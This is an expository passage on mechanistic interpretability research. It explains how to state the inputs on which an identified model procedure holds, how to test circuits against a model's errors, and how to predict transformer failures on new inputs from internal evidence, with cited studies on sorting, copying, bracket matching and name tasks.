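Training settings can determine whether a model learns separate parts or whole combinations. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply two operations in a row to a number, each chosen from adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out subtracting 2 and 8 in either order. No other pair lowers the number by 10, so the model can't answer by reusing a total change it saw in training.

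With large initial weights, models memorized the training data and did poorly even on familiar pairs. With intermediate weights, they learned the familiar pairs but failed on new ones. With small initial weights, they solved both, and stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights.

Internal evidence fits this division. The researchers hid the second operation and compared the model's outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1. The outputs were similar only in models that solved the new pairs. Small initial weights and strong weight decay also helped on SCAN, where models saw "turn left" only by itself in training and were then tested on commands that combined it with other parts.

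In the arithmetic task, both held-out operations had appeared in second place after other operations during training. The experiment therefore resembles Wang and colleagues' test on new combinations of familiar facts, which ordinary transformers eventually learn to handle. It doesn't show that small initial weights would make a never-combined fact available to the upper layers. Initial weights also affect which procedure a model learns in the sorting task, but there the relative scale of the two layers matters.

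### Which failures would remain at a fixed length

| Failure | With length held fixed | Related length failure |
|---|---|---|
| Second fact never used in a combination | Remains | Position vectors that training never reached |
| Unseen pair of operations | Remains | A table of counts with missing entries |
| Function symbol in a new place | Remains | Tokens at unfamiliar positions within the trained range |
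| Matching items by list position | Absent with up to eight items | Copying by position |
| Long chains in looped models | Absent at trained lengths | Errors that build up over a long output |

The two-fact queries in the small models always contain three tokens, an entity and two relations, whether the model succeeds or fails. Unfamiliar positions and attention dilution therefore can't cause the failure. The underlying cause is the same as with untrained position vectors, in that training never adjusted the weights the new input depends on. A researcher can supply the missing training without longer inputs, by shifting positions at random to train the position vectors, or by using each fact as a second step to train two-fact queries.

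Allen-Zhu's questions involve both kinds of problem. Models already did poorly when the text was only a few short sentences, and adding background text made them do worse. A test that varied only the amount of text would miss the weakness at the shortest length.

Choosing test questions at random can hide a composition failure, just as testing addition on random sums can hide a failure on long carry chains. With 7.2 training questions per fact, drawn at random from all possible combinations, more than 999 facts in 1,000 would occur as a second step at least once. A model could then score almost perfectly on the held-out questions and still be unable to use a new fact that it had learned only in isolation.

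## Stating the inputs on which an identified procedure holds

A procedure's domain of validity is the set of inputs on which the researcher claims the procedure determines the model's output, together with the allowed error rate.

The set of inputs on which the procedure determines the output can differ from the set that the model gets right. When the prime-period copier fails on strings of more than about 5,000 letters, it is probably still following its procedure, which can't distinguish positions that far apart. A full statement therefore covers both sets.

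### What to record

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Procedure | A rule precise enough to give an answer for any input |
| Model and checkpoint | Architecture, training data, seed and training step |
| Format and tokenization | Layout, separators, and how the text splits into tokens |
| Length | A range and its unit |
| Content | Limits on repetition, spacing, carry chains or similar features |
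| Precision and decoding | The number format, and how the model chooses each token |
| Error rate | The share of errors allowed, per token or per output, and on which inputs |
| Evidence | Sampling, intervention or proof, for each limit |

The checkpoint matters because further training can make a working model fail. When Gatmiry and colleagues continued training 775 sorters from step 60,000 to step 100,000, none switched between the single-stage and two-stage procedures, but 16 stopped solving the task.

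The meaning of a length limit depends on tokenization, because a limit in letters doesn't convert neatly into tokens. Guo and colleagues point out that one common tokenizer turns 300 copies of the letter b into 75 tokens of four letters each. A run of 301 would need at least one token of a different length.

A description of the inputs on which a procedure holds has to specify their content as well as their length. Wen and colleagues tested commercial models on strings of exactly 1,000 symbols, and the models made more copying errors as the strings became more repetitive. For addition, the relevant condition is the number of consecutive columns that sum to 9.

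Numerical precision can matter because rounding may erase small differences in attention. The decoding method matters even when the internal computation stays the same. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.999 makes no errors if it always takes its top prediction, but if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes a 1,000-token answer without error only 37 percent of the time.

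Sampling, interventions and proofs support different claims. Sampling estimates the error rate on inputs drawn the same way as the sample. If a model makes no errors on n independent inputs, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. An intervention shows that a component affects the output on the inputs tested. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions.

### A statement for a single-stage sorter

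Take one of Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage sorters, trained on lists of 32 different numbers from 1 to 256. A statement for it might be:

| Entry | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | One attention head favours the next larger number, and later layers select it from a few candidates | Removing the second attention layer changes nothing; the role of the later layers is a hypothesis |
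| Model | Two layers with one head each, no positional encoding, one named seed, step 60,000 | Training record |
| Format | Different whole numbers from 1 to 256, one token each, then a separator | Sampling |
| Length | 32 numbers | Sampling |
| Content | No more than four consecutive integers in a row, and no gap above 40 | Sampling |
| Precision and decoding | As in training; top prediction at each step | Sampling |
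| Error rate | At most 0.1 percent of random lists that meet these conditions | Sampling |

The content limits assume that the model correctly sorts a random test set of 4,096 lists, consistent with the reported perfect accuracy. Such a set contains about 210 runs of four consecutive integers and 370 gaps above 40, enough to expose a frequent problem with either. It contains only about 24 runs of five, so even if the model sorted all of them correctly, its true error rate on them could still be 12 percent. It probably contains no runs of eight, so testing a claim about longer runs requires lists built to contain them.

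Saying that a model "works up to length 32" would mislead readers about two kinds of list. A list of 32 consecutive integers meets the condition, but single-stage models get 11 percent of its tokens wrong. The chance of drawing such a list at random is about 10^(−39), and training used about 250 million lists, so neither training nor a random test would include one. Models may also fail on very short lists. When three random numbers from 1 to 256 are sorted, adjacent values are 64 apart on average, compared with 8 in the training lists, and every sorter failed abruptly once a gap exceeded some size.

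### A statement for the prime-period copier

Guo and colleagues trained three copiers with different seeds. For seed 44, the statement might be:

| Entry | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Four heads record the distance from the latest marker modulo 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the second layer uses these remainders to find the next source position | The drop in accuracy between 5,000 and 5,008 letters; no intervention |
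| Model | Two layers, width 256, seed 44, final checkpoint | Training record |
| Format | Lowercase letters, one token each, with markers around the source | Sampling |
| Length | Up to 2,000 letters, or up to 5,000 with a higher error rate | Sampling at every eighth length |
| Content | Random letters, runs averaging about 100 letters, or one letter throughout | Sampling |
| Precision and decoding | Inputs and weights of linear layers rounded to 8 bits, rotation angles computed in 32 bits; top prediction at each step | Sampling |
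| Error rate | Up to 2,000 letters, below 4 percent at each tested length; from 2,008 to 5,000, about 0.4 percent on average for random letters and 4 percent at the worst length | 96 strings of each kind per length |

The summary "works up to length 5,005", where 5,005 is the product of the four periods, leaves out large differences between seeds. At its worst length between 2,008 and 5,000, the seed-42 model copied 44 percent of random strings correctly, while the seed-44 model never fell below 96 percent.

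The number is also slightly too high. The end marker comes one position after the last letter, and it must not share its remainders with the markers at distance 0. The procedure is therefore unambiguous only up to 5,003 letters. The tests can't confirm the exact limit because they jump from 5,000 to 5,008 letters.

The model also sometimes succeeds beyond the limit. On strings of one letter repeated 5,008 to 10,000 times, the seed-42 model copied 42 percent correctly, compared with 1.6 percent for the seed-44 model. Confusing two identical letters causes no copying error, so the procedure may still determine the output well beyond the length at which the model fails to copy random strings.

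### A carry variable that seemed to be there

The choice of inputs for interventions can lead a researcher to identify the wrong variable. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry in two-digit addition. They copied part of a model's internal state from one sum into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should if that part held the carry.

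Suppose the original sum is 17 + 25 = 42, which has a carry from the units column. The table shows what two different swaps predict:

| Second sum | Answer if the swap moves the carry | Answer if the swap moves the answer's tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 + 25 = 38 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

The first pair can't be used to tell a carry from a tens digit, because the two change together. On pairs designed to change the carry in this way, the carry seemed to appear in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, at the last token, but the same test failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the swap probably moved the tens digit of the answer.

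On a mixture of both kinds of pair, the best method matched the carry prediction 65 percent of the time at its best layer. The model may have no separate carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The evidence entry should therefore describe how the researcher chose the pairs and which rival variables those pairs can rule out. The benchmark also excluded sums that the model got wrong, so even a successful test would cover only correct answers.

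### A circuit that worked where its algorithm should fail

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence. If a prompt mentions John and Mary visiting a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the circuit outputs "Mary". The original description has three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" in the middle. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm should have no name left to output. In a further variant, Mary occurs three times. The researchers measured the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

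| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary occurs once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the whole model on the new prompts because researchers test a circuit by replacing the information that flows outside it with averages. In this circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive direct input from only one place, the second "John". The test therefore removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated. The heads could detect only the repetition of "John", so later heads suppressed that name and the circuit answered "Mary".

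Nainani and colleagues then restored the connections from the later mentions of Mary, which brought the circuit's scores closer to the full model's with the same 26 heads. They describe the circuit as generalizing surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads, but the original connections did not explain the model's behaviour on the new prompts.

The original description, "remove repeated names", needs a narrower domain, such as prompts in which exactly one name repeats, because it doesn't describe what the model does when both repeat. In that case the model still gives the right name about 89 percent of the probability when only the two names are compared, and it does better when Mary comes first in the sentence. This looks more like competition between the two names than the removal of both. A description that also covered these prompts would need a rule for that competition, which the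 researchers have only partly worked out.

### Whether circuits reproduce mistakes

If a circuit answers correctly on an input that the model gets wrong, the circuit doesn't explain the model's answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues checked for this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) by comparing circuits with the model separately on inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong.

On the same name task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time and reproduce none of its errors. When the researchers replaced the rest of the model with averages, the circuits they tested matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its wrong ones.

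One possible reason some circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers is that models usually make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. The gap disappeared on some science questions but persisted for every circuit on the name task. One circuit for completing Python documentation had no such gap, but it was not very accurate overall, reproducing 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of correct answers.

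Many of the errors that the original circuit failed to reproduce came from heads it left out. Adding 63 combinations of heads and positions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41 percent.

Some of these heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would retrieve for the word "snack", the expanded circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original three-step description mentions only names, so a reader wouldn't expect the object to matter.

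A circuit that agrees with the model on 99 percent of short inputs may still get long inputs right where the model gets them wrong. The error-rate entry should therefore give separate figures for the model's right and wrong answers, and when the model is wrong, it should count the circuit as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer. This matters most for explaining failures on long inputs, where most of the model's answers can be wrong. Reproducing the model's errors still doesn't establish the mechanism, because a different computation could make the same mistakes.

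### Translating the model into a program

A circuit usually describes connections between particular positions, so it doesn't directly define a procedure for inputs of every length. In copying, for example, the token to retrieve could be anywhere in the source, and a circuit may need a separate connection to each position. A program can replace all of these connections with one instruction, such as "find the earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token".

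Huang and colleagues obtain such programs by translating trained transformers. The first version of each program has a separate variable for each path through the model's layers, so it can be very long. Removing the parts that have little effect shortened one program, which finds the most frequent symbol in a string, from 16,201,616 lines to three.

Among tasks where models generalized to longer inputs, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on every task where models didn't generalize. The experiments covered small GPT-2-style models with absolute position vectors, so the method may not work on a large language model.

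Researchers can run an extracted program at any length, but they check its agreement with the model only on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues require the program and the model to make the same predictions on 90 percent of inputs of up to 150 tokens. If input lengths were spread evenly, a program could match the model on every input of up to 135 tokens, differ on every longer one, and still pass. Reporting agreement separately for each length would reveal this.

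The method also has a drawback for explaining failures. When the researchers required agreement only at training lengths, they could extract programs from some models that failed on longer inputs. But those programs may not match the models on the longer inputs, so they don't explain why the models fail there.

### Proving a bound from the mechanism

Proofs can cover inputs that no test would sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a short list.

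The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical as lists get longer. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and 280 trillion lists of eight. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. If the model attends more to larger numbers, a researcher can calculate the smallest attention margin over a group of lists and show that it is large enough for the model to output the right answer on all of them.

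Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of it gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main difficulty was small, unstructured errors in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice, so the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the measured accuracy.

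The copier's mechanism is clear, but its correctness after training remains to be proved. Guo and colleagues proved that a transformer can copy correctly with some choice of weights, but their proof doesn't cover the weights that training found. In an idealized version with the same four periods, the correct source position scores 0 before scaling, and the closest competitor, which differs only in that its remainder modulo 13 is off by one, scores about −0.11. A proof for a trained copier would have to show that the learned scores keep a large enough gap between the correct source and its competitors at every position and for every string in the stated domain.

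### Can any list of conditions be complete?

Researchers can never list everything that might change a model's answer. For example, they discovered only after finding errors that the object word has an effect in GPT-2 small, and that a language model counted apples correctly when they were separated by commas but not by spaces. A critic could reasonably conclude that a stated domain is just a list of the failures found so far.

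A partial solution is to define the domain by what it includes. "Lists of 32 different whole numbers, drawn uniformly from 1 to 256" excludes every other format without listing them. An error rate measured on a random sample of these lists then includes errors from exceptions nobody has identified, and it applies to users whose inputs come from the same distribution. But a user who sorts consecutive invoice numbers may submit only lists of a kind that a random test almost never contains. That user needs a separate test of consecutive numbers or a proof that covers them.

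The objection is weaker for small models with a fixed vocabulary and format, because a proof can in principle cover every allowed input. It remains serious for language models, which accept any text. For language models, the most useful statement of the domain lists the conditions that researchers varied and those they held fixed. A prompt that changes a fixed condition, even just the separator, is outside the domain until someone tests it.

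## Checking an explanation by predicting failures in advance

If an explanation correctly describes the procedure a model follows, researchers can use it to predict which new inputs the model will get wrong. A model that copies letters and tracks position with four remainders should start failing just after 5,005 letters, where the combination of remainders begins to repeat. A model that sorts numbers but confuses close ones should struggle with consecutive integers even in a short list. If researchers write down these predictions before running the inputs, the results can show that the explanation is wrong.

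### The order of the test

1. Analyse the model using only inputs from the training range. Every choice of head, layer or probe comes from these inputs.
2. Choose the new inputs and write down the answer that the procedure gives for each one, right or wrong.
3. Fix the scoring, the result that would count against the explanation, and a baseline forecast that ignores the model's internals.
4. Run the inputs and report every forecast, including the failed ones.

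The list should include inputs that the procedure gets right, matched in length and apparent difficulty to those it gets wrong. For example, the addition circuit that uses only the next two columns to the right gets the leading digit of 3446 + 2554 wrong but that of 3446 + 2564 right, because the tens digits in the second sum produce a carry on their own. Both sums have four-digit numbers and a carry that passes through the hundreds, so a general difficulty with long sums or carries would not produce this difference.

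The baseline could be the accuracy of similar models at each length, the most common wrong answer, or the model's own confidence. If the baseline predicts the results as well as the internal analysis does, the analysis may still be correct, but the test provides no evidence for it.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) followed an unusually strict version of this protocol. They forecast which grammatical rules, such as using "she" after a girl's name, small language models would keep until the end of training. Before reading the relevant data, they committed each metric, threshold and predicted direction to version control, which keeps a dated record of changes. They reported failed forecasts as failures, including one that missed by 0.008.

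Li and Sreedhar also set conditions under which a forecast would count as neither a success nor a failure. In one experiment, they reversed about 65 percent of the training examples that supported the pronoun rule. All three models lost the rule, as predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so Li and Sreedhar did not count the result as a success.

### Why the particular wrong answer matters

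Explanations based on untrained positions, attention dilution and shortcuts all predict lower accuracy on longer inputs, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish between them. A prediction of which wrong answer the model will give is much easier to refute.

Suppose an explanation predicts which wrong leading digit a model will give for each of ten sums, and the model gives the predicted digit in eight. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, random guessing would match at least eight less than once in a million attempts. But errors are rarely spread so evenly. If half of the model's wrong digits are one too low, always guessing "one too low" would match at least eight about 5 percent of the time. The baseline therefore has to include the common errors, and the best test inputs are those on which the explanation predicts something other than a common error.

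Zhang and colleagues tried to make circuits reproduce more of GPT-2 small's errors on the name task. One method filled in the omitted parts of the model with activations from prompts that the model had got wrong. This helped, but a simple baseline that raised the score of the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors. Across their tasks, matching the model's overall error rate did not consistently reproduce its specific wrong answers. An explanation can therefore correctly predict that accuracy will fall from 99 to 90 percent but be wrong about which inputs fail.

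C-RASP forecasts which tasks transformers should generalize on, but not which inputs a particular trained model will get wrong.

### How explanations fitted afterwards go wrong

A researcher who already knows which inputs failed has many ways to find a matching explanation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them were related to an error, about seven would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, and testing several measures per head would produce more false matches.

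Two different explanations may fit every known input equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model. The doctors in its training data are all men, and no other men appear. A neuron that is active on every sentence about these doctors could be responding to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model may be choosing grammatical gender by profession, a bias it would not have if the neuron responds to men. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish the two explanations.

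Interventions narrow the choice of explanation but may not settle it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that ablating a component can show that it matters without showing what it does. The result also depends on how the rest of the system responds. For example, briefly silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

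### Forecasting which bracket rule a model follows

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* is one of the few studies that predict how models will behave on new inputs by examining their internals only on familiar ones. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

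| String | Kind of input | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()` | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `())(()` | New | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `)(()` | New | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The new strings all have equal counts and incorrect nesting. They are no longer than the training strings, so they test generalization to a new kind of input, not to greater length.

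The researchers looked at attention from the end marker. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In the string `())(()`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations if it gives all of them more attention than any other position, or gives all of them less. The researchers predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule on new strings if at least one head tracked violations in at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings.

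Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. The forecast identified 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half. The label "nesting" fits some of these models only loosely, since only 28 of the 270 models rejected at least 90 percent of the new strings, and only three rejected them all.

The researchers then compared forecasts on held-out models. The score in this table is the chance that a forecast ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

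| Forecast based on | Familiar training settings | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a researcher had already seen models with the same depth and weight decay, they could forecast the rule better without looking inside the models. Internal evidence is useful when the combination is new. Even then, general statistics, such as how much attention falls near the end of the string, predicted the rule about as well as the heads did. Knowing that a head tracks violations makes the forecast easier to understand but no more accurate.

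### The models that judged by the first symbol

A third group of 18 models accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others, so they followed neither rule. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and they made up 60 percent of the models with those settings.

These models consistently rejected the new strings that begin with a closing bracket. Such strings make up about 55 percent of the new strings, so the models seem to be guessing if we look only at their overall rejection rate.

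The first-symbol rule would have mislabelled half of the unbalanced training strings, yet these models classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. The researchers suggest that the rule is left over from early training and the finished model suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Other one-layer models often scored the same 55 percent at some stage of training, which fits this account, but nobody has identified the circuit.

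The attention forecast could not have identified this group in advance. No one-layer model had a head that tracks violations, so the forecast was only that these models would not follow the nesting rule. It could not distinguish models that count from models that judge by the first symbol. An explanation based on two candidate rules can miss a third that the model rarely uses on familiar inputs.

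### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Most of the predictive heads were what the researchers call sign-matching heads. Such a head attends to violations if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. A rarer type, the violation-detecting head, attends to violations in either case.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads support the rule, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern. Sign-matching heads therefore seem both to be common in models that follow the nesting rule and to make those models follow it less well.

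This result is weaker evidence against causal explanations than it first appears, because the researchers had sorted the heads by their attention on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen yet. When they sorted the heads by their attention on familiar strings, as the forecast does, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones, which may explain the difference.

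The researchers also studied 79 models on the earlier task of turning statements into questions. The presence of a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted that a model would move that verb, rather than the first auxiliary, on new sentences. But ablating these heads changed average accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point.

However, the forecast was also weak. The forecast from heads was right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for simply predicting that every model would mostly move the main auxiliary, as the reported figures imply about 53 of the 79 models did. It was better at identifying the models in the clearly hierarchical cluster, with a ranking score of 0.76.

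### Predicting correctness from causal variables

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variables a model uses predict its behavior better than other internal information does. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified.

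Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable it needs. In the name task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name mentioned:

1. The model reads a new prompt in which the answer is the first name.
2. The researcher copies the part of its internal state that should hold "first" into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
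3. If the state really holds "first", the model should now answer each of those prompts with its own first name. The more often it does, the more likely the method considers the answer to the new prompt to be correct.

Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the same part of the state. It treats an answer as doubtful if the classifier's confidence is low.

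The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with probes trained to predict correctness from other internal states. The table uses the same ranking score as for the bracket models, now for telling correct answers from wrong ones, first on familiar prompts and then on changed ones. The confidence figures are the best of four variants:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
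|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Name task, with Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Country of a city, with different examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU exam, with a misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. Value probing was less reliable, with scores from 0.61 to 0.87.

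Counterfactual simulation differs from the methods it is compared with in both its procedure and the information it uses, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe to the causal variables and to the parts of the model's state outside them. In that comparison, causal information generally transfers better. The probes on causal variables did better in seven of the ten settings, nearly tied in two, and did clearly worse in one, a rephrased version of the name task (0.67 against 0.75).

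A variable can also affect the answer but predict errors poorly. Some early-layer states scored almost perfectly on the intervention test but were poor predictors of correctness, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

Unlike the four-step test, this method can't list the failing inputs beforehand, because the model has to process each new input before the researcher can read its state. The method can flag a doubtful answer, but it predicts only whether the answer is wrong, not what the wrong answer will be. Only one of the ten settings used longer inputs, and there the model's confidence scored higher (0.93) than the probe on causal variables (0.83).

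### Inputs designed to fool a known mechanism

A researcher who understands a mechanism can also build an input that should break it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can continue text wrapped at a fixed width. To place the next line break, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

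Several attention heads compute this estimate together. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this token count to characters, using an average of about four per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 percent of the variance in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

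Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what these heads do in other kinds of text. In files that list changes to code, some of them attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into a passage without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both "@@" and the line break, and the model's top prediction was no longer a line break. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter.

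To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79 but left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

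This failure is specific enough to be good evidence for the mechanism, though the forecast could have been even more precise. If the heads fully restarted their count at a marker 30 characters into the line, the model should place the next break about 30 characters too late. The heads still gave some attention to the real line break, so the expected shift is smaller. A researcher could estimate the shift from the attention weights and test that estimate by varying the marker's position.

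### Must a good explanation be causally faithful?

An explanation is causally faithful if the components it names produce the behaviour in the way it describes. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* argues that an explanation can be useful without meeting this standard, because an internal pattern can be a sign of the rule a model follows even if the model doesn't use that pattern to carry out the rule. Engineers could use such patterns to warn users about likely failures without tracing every circuit.

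The bracket models also provide evidence against relying on ablations alone. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percentage points but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested these heads only on familiar strings could have concluded that they hardly mattered. Attention patterns predicted behaviour here, although Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing their standards for falsifiable, reproducible and predictive explanations.

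Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend the need for causal evidence. A sign that predicts failure on one set of inputs may depend on a correlation that disappears on another, and you can't tell from the prediction alone when that will happen. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail elsewhere.

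They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown, for example by calling a set of components "the circuit" when ablation had shown only that the set affects the output. In this pilot study, they judged claims partly by their verbs, so the result measures ambiguous wording better than error.

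The experiments by Huang and colleagues support the causal side, because causal variables usually kept more of their predictive value when the prompts changed. In the bracket study, forecasts got worse on unseen training settings, as Joshi and colleagues would expect, but remained well above chance.

Part of the disagreement is about purpose. A researcher choosing the safest of 50 trained models needs only a reliable predictor of failure, provided that it beats the baseline on models trained in new ways. Explaining why a model gave a particular wrong answer, or repairing the model, requires knowing what produced the answer. An attention head that is merely correlated with the nesting rule doesn't explain the answer, and changing that head might make the model worse.

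The bracket models would be a good place to test whether causal features also give better forecasts. Using only familiar strings, a researcher could divide the predictive patterns into those that affect the model's answers under intervention and those that don't. They would then record a forecast from each group for models with new depths, new training settings and longer strings, including which strings each model will wrongly accept. If only the causal patterns stayed accurate, finding a faithful explanation would be worth the extra work even for someone who only wants forecasts. If both groups held up equally well, the extra work would be justified only for explaining or repairing a model.
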